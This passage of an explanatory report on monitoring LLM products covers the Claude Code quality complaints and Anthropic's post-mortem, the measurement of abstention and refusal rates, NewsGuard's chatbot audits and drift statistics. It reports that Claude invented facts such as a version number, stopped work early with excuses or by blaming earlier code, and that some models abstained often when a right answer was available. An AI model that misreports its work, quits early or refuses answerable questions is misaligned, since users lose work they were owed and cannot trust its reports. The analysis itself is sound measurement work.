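The analysis attributes these changes to the model reasoning less before it acts. It estimates that the median length of a block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in the first period to about 720 in late February. On this account, a model that reasons less takes the easiest step available and edits a file without studying the code around it. In March, Claude Code also stopped showing the text of the reasoning, which, according to the analysis, kept users from noticing the reduction.

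### Anthropic's reply and post-mortem

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny). He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The hidden text was also missing from the logs on users' computers, which he thought had probably distorted the analysis. But he named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each step. In early March, it lowered the default effort setting to medium.

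Later in the discussion, Cherny examined five transcripts from another user, who had set effort to high. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking, but the user soon reported similarly poor results without it.

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes.

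| Change | In effect | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | From 4 March |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Last week only |
| Prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | None |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort because some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks.

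The bug came from a change meant to make old sessions faster to resume. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of which files it had changed but gradually lost its record of why, and users noticed repetition and odd choices of tools. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find it.

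The prompt line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in the final reply. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced any of these problems. User complaints came first, as they had with the 2025 routing error. Each change affected different users at different times, and early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

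### Do the three changes explain the logs?

InfoQ wrote that the symptoms in the analysis match the three causes closely, but the dates don't fit well. There were 6.3 reads per edit in the week of 2 February, 5.2 in the next week and 2.8 in the week of 16 February. More than four fifths of the total fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had therefore happened before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The other two changes came too late to affect the figure of 2.0.

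The lower default may not have applied to these sessions. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, a user who said he had written the analysis reported poor results even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking off. He didn't say when the team had adopted those settings. The estimated reasoning length is consistent with this account, since it stayed at about 560 to 600 characters before and after the default changed.

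A controlled comparison also suggests that effort has too small an effect to explain the fall in Vanik's logs. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels on the same tasks. Their figures work out to about 1.40 file reads per file change at high effort and 1.35 at medium, a fall of about 3%. Going from the highest level to the lowest reduced the ratio by 29%, whereas it fell by 70% in Vanik's logs. However, Opus 4.6 may respond to effort differently, and the benchmark tasks were probably simpler than Vanik's work on compilers and graphics drivers.

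The introduction of adaptive thinking only partly matches the timing of the drop in reads per edit. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week Anthropic introduced it to 2.8 the next week, but they had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before then. The 21.8 figure covers only the first three days of the logs, so it may reflect a few unusual sessions. Anthropic also introduced adaptive thinking with a new model, and the analysis reports its figures by date, not by model version. The first period in the analysis, used as the baseline, includes days before and after the change. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

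The work changed as well. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,160 edits in the first two weeks, or 83 a day, and about 14,400 in the next 23 days, or more than 600 a day. If the new sessions involved less investigation and more coding, that alone would have lowered the number of reads per edit. In March, 26% of model requests came from agents that Claude had launched to help with larger jobs. When one agent reads a file and another edits it, a count based on each agent's own history would record an edit without a read.

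The growth is hard to measure from these logs. The analysis reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, but its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks. A request can lead to several tool calls, but an average above ten seems unlikely, so the February total probably leaves out many requests.

Hiding the reasoning affected only some of the measures. Reads and edits stayed in the logs whether or not Claude Code displayed the reasoning, so the change in display can't explain the fall in reads per edit. It also can't explain the shorter reasoning in late February, when the text was still visible. From mid-March, however, Vanik had to estimate the length of the reasoning from the length of a code attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 while both were visible, but nobody outside Anthropic could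 check whether this still held once the text was hidden.

Another measure in the analysis is weaker evidence than it appears. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point" or blamed a fault on earlier code. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he built it in response to these incidents, so if it wasn't running earlier, Claude may have used the same phrases before that date without being counted. The counts by type of phrase also add up to 149, not 173.

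Interruptions are better evidence that users were dissatisfied. A person supervising more agents has less time to watch each one, which should lower the number of interruptions per call, but the rate rose more than sixfold by March. Closer supervision may account for part of the increase, since Vanik went back to running single sessions once he distrusted the results.

*Thinking Depth Regression* argues that the behaviour in the logs matters whatever caused it, and that software could block edits to files the agent hasn't read. This would prevent some careless edits, but it would also make the share of edits without a prior read less useful as a signal. That share would fall to zero even if the agent only opened each file briefly and understood the code no better.

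The logs show that in this team's work Claude read less before it edited and users stopped it more often, but not how much of this came from the new model, adaptive thinking or the new workload, or how common it was among other users. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that success rates rose between October and April in sessions that produced code, but an average over so many users could rise while a few teams with difficult projects got worse results. Vanik could have separated the causes by running the same tasks with the January and March configurations. Anthropic's telemetry recorded the effort level of each request, so the company could have compared sessions with similar tasks but different settings. Its post-mortem reports no such comparison for February.

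## What does a change in the rate of declined answers mean?

After any searches and tool calls, a product either answers the request or abstains. If the shop's assistant can't find the kettle refund, it may hand the customer over to staff, which the shop's evaluation counts as correct when the policy requires a handover. If the assistant later hands over fewer cases, it may have become better at resolving them, or it may be guessing more often. The abstention rate falls either way, so the shop also needs to know which kind of abstention became rarer and whether the additional answers are right.

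### Kinds of abstention

| Kind | Example from the shop | How to find it in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | The assistant won't reveal another customer's address | The text of the reply, or a code from the filter that blocked the request |
| Admitted ignorance | It says it doesn't know when a kettle will be back in stock | The text of the reply |
| Clarifying question | It asks for the order number | The text, and whether an answer followed later |
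| Empty retrieval | The search finds no page about gift cards, so the product sends a standard apology | The number of documents the search returned |
| Handover | It transfers a disputed damage claim to staff | The call to the transfer tool |
| Partial answer | It explains the return period but not where the refund is | A comparison of the reply with the question |

Each kind of declined answer calls for a different response. More empty retrievals may mean that a help page is missing, while more policy refusals may mean that a filter has become too strict. Abbas and colleagues argue that the practical question is which response should follow each kind of uncertainty, not how often a product should refuse. One kind can also replace another without changing the total abstention rate. For example, if the shop starts transferring customers to staff whenever a search finds nothing, handovers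 replace the standard apologies.

The rate also depends on whether the shop counts conversations or replies. If the assistant asks a customer for an order number and then gives the refund date, the customer has received an answer, so counting by conversation gives no abstention. Counting by reply gives one abstention in two, because the first reply only asked for the order number.

Monitoring needs an explicit rule for whether partial answers and clarifying questions count as declined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model to label 7,376 replies. The paper counts a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable details, and labels a reply that only asks for missing information as ambiguous. Another team could reasonably choose different rules and get a different refusal rate from the same replies.

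### Detecting abstention from the text

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for typical phrases. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning, classifies a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it's important to". This rule would count "You cannot return opened headphones" as a refusal, although it may answer the customer's question, and would miss "I'm unable to help with that".

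Declined answers are hard to detect by text search even when the model is told what wording to use. *sudoLLM* (2025) instructed models to refuse unsafe requests with one fixed message, but the models produced many variations of it. Searching for "sorry" also matched medical answers that began by sympathizing with the user and then gave advice.

When a list of phrases is used to detect refusals, the measured refusal rate can change even if the true rate hasn't. Suppose the assistant declines 10% of requests and the list catches nine in ten of these refusals, for a measured rate of 9%. After a model update, the assistant still declines 10%, but it now often writes "That's outside what I can help with", and the list catches only three in ten. The measured rate falls to 3%. Correcting for the list's errors doesn't help if the correction uses error rates measured on the old model.

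Trained classifiers depend less on exact wording than phrase matching does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two refusal detectors with human labels on replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. The classifier WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned partial answers, on which people also disagree. But if a product declines only 5% of requests, errors on 3.7% of replies could still badly distort the measured rate.

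A classifier may also do worse on a particular product than on a general test. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made refusal classifiers learn from generic data and may miss an application's own ways of declining. It suggests training a classifier on the application's replies or having a general-purpose language model judge them. A language model can use more context, but its judgments may change when its supplier updates it.

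The shop can avoid some of this guesswork by having its software write an outcome code to each trace, such as "answered", "no documents found" or "transferred". The code is reliable for steps the software carries out, such as transfers, because the software can record them as it makes them. It is less reliable if the model chooses the code, since the model may mark an evasive reply as "answered", and a new model may apply the codes differently. After each model change, staff should read a sample of replies, including some that the detector counted as answers, because any missed refusals will be among those.

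### Coverage and errors among answered requests

Coverage is the share of requests that the product answers. Some products compute an uncertainty score $u(x)$ for each request $x$ and answer only if the score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. For such a product, Abbas and colleagues define coverage $\kappa$ and selective risk $R_{\text{sel}}$ as

$$\kappa(\tau) = \Pr(u(x) \le \tau), \qquad R_{\text{sel}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{y},y) \mid u(x) \le \tau]$$

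Here $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ is the loss from answering $\hat{y}$ when the right answer is $y$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among answered requests. In many products the threshold is an instruction in the prompt, such as "transfer the customer if you are unsure", rather than a number.

Raising the threshold makes the product answer more requests. If the score is a good guide to difficulty, the additional requests are harder, and the error rate among answered requests rises. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays the same however many requests the product answers, and abstaining only reduces the number of answers.

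In an invented example, a product receives 1,000 questions before a change to its rules for declining and 1,000 similar ones afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered (coverage) | 700 (70%) | 950 (95%) |
| Right | 665 (66.5%) | 760 (76%) |
| Wrong | 35 (3.5%) | 190 (19%) |
| Declined | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong among answered | 5% | 20% |

A developer who tracks only right answers sees an improvement of 9.5 percentage points, although the number of wrong answers has more than quintupled. If the product handles the first 700 questions as before, then of the 250 questions it used to decline and now answers, it gets 95 right and 155 (62%) wrong.

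Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −$c$ and an abstention scores 0, the total is 665 − 35$c$ before the change and 760 − 190$c$ after it. The change therefore raises the total only if $c$ is below 95/155, or about 0.61. But abstaining usually has a downside because, as Abbas and colleagues point out, the unfinished work moves to the user or to a human reviewer. If each abstention scores −0.5 instead, avoiding 250 of them adds 125 to the benefit of the change, which is then worthwhile as long as $c$ is below 220/155, or about 1.42.

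OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argued in 2025 that tests which count only right answers reward guessing, as they did for o4-mini on SimpleQA.

Higher coverage can also come from a better model. To tell a better model from a looser threshold, a developer can compare the two versions at the same coverage. If the new version's 700 most certain answers contained 20 errors instead of 35, the model would have improved, and the extra errors at 95% coverage would come from the threshold. The developer could then keep the new model and make it abstain more often.

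### How often 2026 models abstain

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. In one version of each question, the options were the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Abstaining was a mistake in the first version and the only correct choice in the second. Each model answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

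| Model | Abstained although the right answer was available |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Three Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

If a developer replaced Sol with Astra, the abstention rate on such questions could therefore rise from almost zero to nearly two thirds, even though both models come from OpenAI.

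Removing the right answer had a much smaller effect, raising abstention by 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points). How often a model abstained depended far more on its general tendency to abstain than on whether a right answer was available.

Astra also had the highest overall score, with 54.1% of its responses correct across both versions. But a model that always abstained would have scored 50%, because it would have been right on every question in the second version. The published figures imply that when the right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time. It was usually right when it answered these questions, but it declined many of them. When no right answer was available, it still chose a wrong one about 26% of the time.

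These rates may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where nobody lists abstention as an option. The questions also come from one specialized field, and language models checked the answers instead of experts. Wilcox and colleagues report that AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many types of unanswerable question, found that training models to reason can make them attempt problems they should decline. The high rates for Astra and the Claude models suggest that reasoning models can still abstain often.

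### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, which regularly audits leading chatbots, reports a large fall in abstention. Each audit covers ten false claims circulating in the news. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each chatbot gets three prompts about each claim: one that is neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one from a "malign actor" who wants to produce misinformation. With ten chatbots, this gives 300 responses. Analysts record whether each response refutes the claim, repeats it or does neither, which NewsGuard calls a non-response. A response that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful counts as repeating it.

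NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reported 31% non-responses and 18% repeated falsehoods. A year later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported 0% and 35%. The table also includes NewsGuard's audits for July 2024, November 2024, June 2025 and July 2025. Its last column shows repeated falsehoods as a share of answered prompts.

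| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Refuted the claim | Repeated, among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

As in the invented example, right and wrong answers both became more common between the two Augusts. Refutations rose by 14 percentage points and repeated falsehoods by 17. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). For the same responses, the failure rate therefore either nearly doubled or fell by more than a quarter, depending on whether declining counts as a failure.

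Among answered prompts, the rate of repeated falsehoods rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. Even this increase depends on the choice of months, since the rate was 42% in July 2024 and 21% in July 2025. From July to August 2025, repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points but non-responses fell by only 5, so answering more prompts explains at most a third of that rise. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so the claims change between audits. Each audit has only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeated for all three prompts would add 10 points. The fall in non-responses is much steadier, which makes it better evidence of a lasting change.

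NewsGuard attributes the results to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to unreliable sources, including sites that publish false claims for chatbots to find. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and a greater readiness to answer also made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts. The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes, and web search doesn't explain every result. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of repeated falsehoods rose from 0% to 46% over the year, although Perplexity was already an AI search engine in 2024. Mistral's rate stayed at 37%. Each rate is based on only 30 responses.

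Critics have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some people do use chatbots in these ways. But most users probably don't ask for propaganda in a third of their prompts, so 35% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users see false claims. The broader failure rate also counts refusing to write propaganda as a failure, although many developers would want their product to refuse.

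NewsGuard's audits became quarterly in 2026. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses. Its public summary doesn't give the rate of non-responses, so the error rate among answered prompts could be higher.

Chatbots did much better in other audits from 2026, partly because they were given different questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July, in which six chatbots refuted false claims from Russia, China and Iran in about three quarters of their answers. The 30 questions were neutral or leading, with no malign prompts, and NPR had no separate category for non-responses, so its results aren't comparable with the monitor's. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

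Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks in February 2026. It based each day's questions on that day's BBC reports. The best systems got 94% to 96% right. But accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. NewsGuard's leading prompts also test how chatbots handle false premises.

### When the overall rate hides a change

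A product can also start declining the wrong requests without any change in its overall refusal rate. For example, if a developer sends the same 1,000 requests to two versions of a product, both versions might decline the same number of requests, but the newer one might decline requests it should have answered and answer ones it should have declined.

| Requests | Refused by version 1 | Refused by version 2 |
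|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless | 10 (1.1%) | 50 (5.6%) |
| 100 harmful | 90 (90%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

Version 2 refuses five times as many harmless requests and answers five times as many harmful ones, but a chart of the overall refusal rate would stay flat at 10%.

Developers also can't fully judge an assistant by its refusals of harmful requests alone. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. An assistant that refused every request would match Alexa+ on this test, so developers need to measure refusals of similar requests for accurate news as well.

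Abbas and colleagues propose a statistic that compares outcomes request by request. If $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorizing an action, the statistic is

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

$D$ is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for a request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of the product's traffic. In the example, at least 40 harmless requests changed from answered to refused and at least 40 harmful ones changed from refused to answered, so $D$ is at least 80/1,000, or 8%. It could be as high as 12%, because version 2 may also answer the 10 harmless requests that version 1 refused and refuse the 10 harmful ones that version 1 answered.

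A high $D$ can mean the new version is better or worse. If it had stopped refusing 80 harmless requests, $D$ would also be 8%, so the developer has to look at which requests changed and in which direction.

The developer can't compute $D$ from ordinary logs, because each live request normally goes to only one version. Both versions have to process the same saved requests, so $D$ also depends on the mix of requests in that set. Suppose half of the saved requests are harmful, compared with a tenth of traffic. With at least 4.4% of harmless requests and at least 40% of harmful ones changing, $D$ on this set would be at least 22%. To estimate $D$ for real traffic, the developer has to weight the rate of change for each kind of request by that kind's share of traffic.

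Some outcomes will differ between two runs of the same version. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated prompts about false Kremlin claims, answers differed on whether they supported the claim in 3–4% of comparisons for three chatbots and in 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If outcome types varied that much, a $D$ of 8% would be well above the variation between runs for the first three and well within it for Gemini. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a study of small models, warns that comparing refusals item by item overstates the damage from training unless researchers allow for the original model's variation between runs. A developer can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the saved requests.

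Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic but don't test it on a real product. They note that it can't detect a change in the content of answers, such as a wrong return period. To catch such errors, the shop has to grade the answers.

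## How can a real shift be told from ordinary variation?

Every signal varies from day to day, even when neither the customers nor the product has changed. If the shop's assistant declines 10% of requests on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, the cause may be a lasting change or just a few extra difficult questions. To tell which, the shop needs to know how much the rate usually varies, how large the difference is and how often it has checked for one.

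### Choosing a baseline

As Anthropic's figures on weekends and tax deadlines show, a baseline should match the later period in day of the week and season. Time of day and device can matter too. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chat assistant Copilot from January to September 2025. On computers, work and careers was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on phones health was the top topic at every hour. If more people started using their phones, the overall mix of topics would shift even if requests on each device stayed the same, so a developer may need a separate baseline for each device.

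Usage also changes more slowly than these cycles. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of language models. The daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, but traffic rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined, while prompts became longer and answers shorter. A baseline from one week in spring would have captured the weekly cycle but would not have matched the requests that arrived in winter.

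A launch can bring in new users with different habits. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), trends in overall use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot reflected differences between people who had started at different times, not changes in what each person did. Chatterji and colleagues found mostly the opposite for ChatGPT, so a developer can't assume either explanation. After a launch, the developer can keep separate baselines for existing and new users.

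Conversations from the same user aren't independent, so a sample is less informative than its size suggests. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one model on Alibaba's cloud sent 90% of its requests. A client could be a person or an application. Most shifts in overall traffic came from changes in how much the largest clients sent.

If each user has $m$ conversations and two conversations from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ conversations carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

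$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the shop samples 10,000 conversations, ten from each of 1,000 customers, and conversations from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then carries about as much information as 3,600 independent conversations, and the margin of error is 1.7 times what a formula that assumes independence would give. The shop could sample one conversation per customer instead, but that would give a customer who wrote once the same weight as one who wrote ten times. To keep the original weights, it can use the full sample and estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole customers with all their conversations.

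### Measuring the size of a shift

The population stability index (PSI) compares two sets of shares. If $w_i$ is the baseline share of intent $i$ and $w'_i$ its current share, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\ln\frac{w'_i}{w_i}$$

Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has risen or fallen. Suppose the mix of billing, account and refund requests moves from 50/30/20 to 30/20/50.

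| Intent | Baseline | Now | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Account access | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Refunds | 20% | 50% | +0.30 | 0.916 | 0.275 |
| All | | | | | 0.418 |

The index is about 0.42, and refunds contribute two thirds of it. It has no upper limit, and it can't be calculated if an intent is new, because the formula then divides by a baseline share of zero. To use it for gift cards, the shop would first have to merge them with another category.

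Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each mix with the average of the two, $\bar w_i = (w_i + w'_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i \log_2\frac{w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w'_i \log_2\frac{w'_i}{\bar w_i}$$

It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no intent in common. For the shop it is 0.073. Some software reports the square root, here 0.27, so two teams could give very different numbers for the same shift.

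Neither measure takes account of chance. The chi-squared test does, by asking how often random sampling would produce a difference at least this large if the true shares had stayed the same. With $n$ independent conversations and known baseline shares, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n \sum_i \frac{(w'_i - w_i)^2}{w_i}$$

With three intents, this statistic exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. If the shop saw the new mix in 100 conversations, the statistic would be 56, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

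| Measure | Question it answers | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | How far apart are the mixes, with extra weight on large relative changes? | 0.42 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | How far apart are they on a scale from 0 to 1? | 0.073 |
| Chi-squared test | Could random sampling explain the difference? | Almost certainly not, with 100 conversations |

### The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25

By a common rule, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher value signals a major change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. Banks use the index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data they used to build a scoring model. The cut-offs are conventions and vary between sources. *Metric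 Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

The cut-offs also aren't tied to harm, because the index doesn't take answer quality into account. If 20% of the shop's traffic moved from billing to account access, the PSI would be 0.20, enough for a closer look and just over the upper limit in *Metric Hub*. Overall quality would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, since the assistant handles both topics well. If 10% moved from billing to refunds, the PSI would be 0.06, which requires no action under the rule, but quality would fall by 2.4 points.

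The PSI also depends on sample size. When nothing has changed, its average is about $(B-1)/n$, where $B$ is the number of categories and $n$ is the number of conversations. This is 0.002 for three intents and 1,000 conversations, but 0.18 for ten intents and 50 conversations, which is above the lower cut-off. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from ten equally common categories with no change in the shares. The PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50, but almost never in samples of 200.

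The shop can find more suitable limits by computing the index between pairs of ordinary weeks to see how large it gets when nothing is wrong. Potgieter and colleagues propose choosing a tolerable change in advance, such as 5 percentage points in any category, and testing whether the real change exceeds it. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues suggest measuring how much the two distributions overlap, which is easier to explain (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). The overlap is the sum of the smaller of each intent's old and new shares, here 30% + 20% + 20% = 70%, so 30% of conversations would have to change intent to turn the old mix into the new one.

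### Too much data and too little

With enough traffic, a test will detect changes too small to matter. Suppose billing rises from 50% to 50.2% of conversations and refunds fall from 20% to 19.8%. In 2,000 conversations, the chi-squared statistic is 0.06, which is ordinary variation. In a million conversations, it is 28, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in a million tries. The shift is the same size in both cases and changes the assistant's overall quality by about 0.05 points.

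Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, found the same problem in US cancer records, which contained roughly 240,000 to 310,000 cases a year. Chi-squared tests showed significant differences between most pairs of years, but Cramér's V, which measures the strength of a difference from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. A developer with heavy traffic should therefore report the size of a shift and its margin of error, because the test will nearly always give a significant result.

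Shifts in rare intents take more conversations to detect. Suppose gift cards make up 0.5% of requests and the shop wants an 80% chance of noticing if their share doubles. With a test at the 5% level, it needs about 4,700 conversations from each period. To notice an intent doubling from 20% to 40%, it needs only about 80 from each period.

Measuring quality on a rare intent takes even more traffic. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 50 on gift cards. If the assistant handles 70% of these correctly, the margin of error is about 13 points, so quality could fall noticeably before the shop could be sure. Collecting 400 gift-card conversations, as many as the original test had for refunds, would take a random sample of 80,000. The shop can save work by using its classifier to find likely gift-card conversations and having staff label only those, but it will miss those the classifier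 assigns to other intents.

### Many segments, many false alarms

An overall average can hide a change that affects only one group, so developers also test segments, such as each intent in each country. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists this as a documented way to detect problems. In one experiment in Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), answer quality declined slightly on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a strong model graded 30% of the answers, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of grading.

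Testing many segments also produces many false alarms. If the shop tests 200 segments every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will average ten false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is about 1 in 30,000. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each segment then triggers an alarm only if chance would produce a difference that large less than 0.025% of the time, which keeps the risk of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. But each segment needs about two and a half times as many conversations to have the same chance of detecting a given shift.

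The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 200 results from least to most likely under chance, finds the last one whose probability is at most its position times 0.025%, and flags that result and all those before it. This limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it suits a team that can look into several alarms a day and tolerate a few mistakes. Neither method corrects for repeating the tests every day.

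### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, sets limits around a signal's usual range and raises an alarm when a value falls outside them. Suppose the assistant's abstention rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The limits are usually set three standard deviations from the average, which would be 7% and 13%. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a statistics software company, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, or about once a year for a daily signal. A team with 200 daily charts would therefore get about one false alarm every two days.

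The standard deviation has to be calculated from the actual daily rates, because a formula that treats every conversation as independent would usually make the limits too narrow. If weekends differ from weekdays, each day also needs to be compared with the average for that day of the week.

A control chart is good at detecting sudden jumps but slow to detect small lasting changes, because it judges each day separately. If the true rate rose to 11%, it would take 44 days on average to cross a limit. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. For a rise in the rate, it uses the formula

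$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rate, $\mu$ is the baseline average and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. Common settings are half a standard deviation for $k$ and five standard deviations for $h$, which for the shop are 0.5 and 5 points. Each day the shop subtracts $\mu + k$ = 10.5 from the abstention rate, adds the result to the previous sum and replaces any negative total with zero.

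| Day | Abstention rate | Rate minus 10.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.4% | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.9% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 11.8% | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11.1% | +0.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 12.3% | +1.8 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 11.2% | +0.7 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 11.9% | +1.4 | 6.2 |

The sum passes 5 on day 8, although no single day's rate comes near the control chart's limit of 13%. The sum was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the change began around day 3. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects a falling rate, which could mean that the assistant has started to guess.

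With a limit of 4, the alarm would have come two days earlier, but a lower limit also causes more false alarms. For independent daily rates that follow a normal distribution, standard calculations give these averages:

| Method | Days until a false alarm | Days to detect a rise from 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 465 | 10 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 4 | 168 | 8 |

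CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects this small shift sooner than the control chart and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the limit speeds up detection by another two days but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. That may be worthwhile for a signal such as refunds without an identity check, where each day of delay can cost money, but probably not for the age of cited documents.

### Tests that allow constant checking

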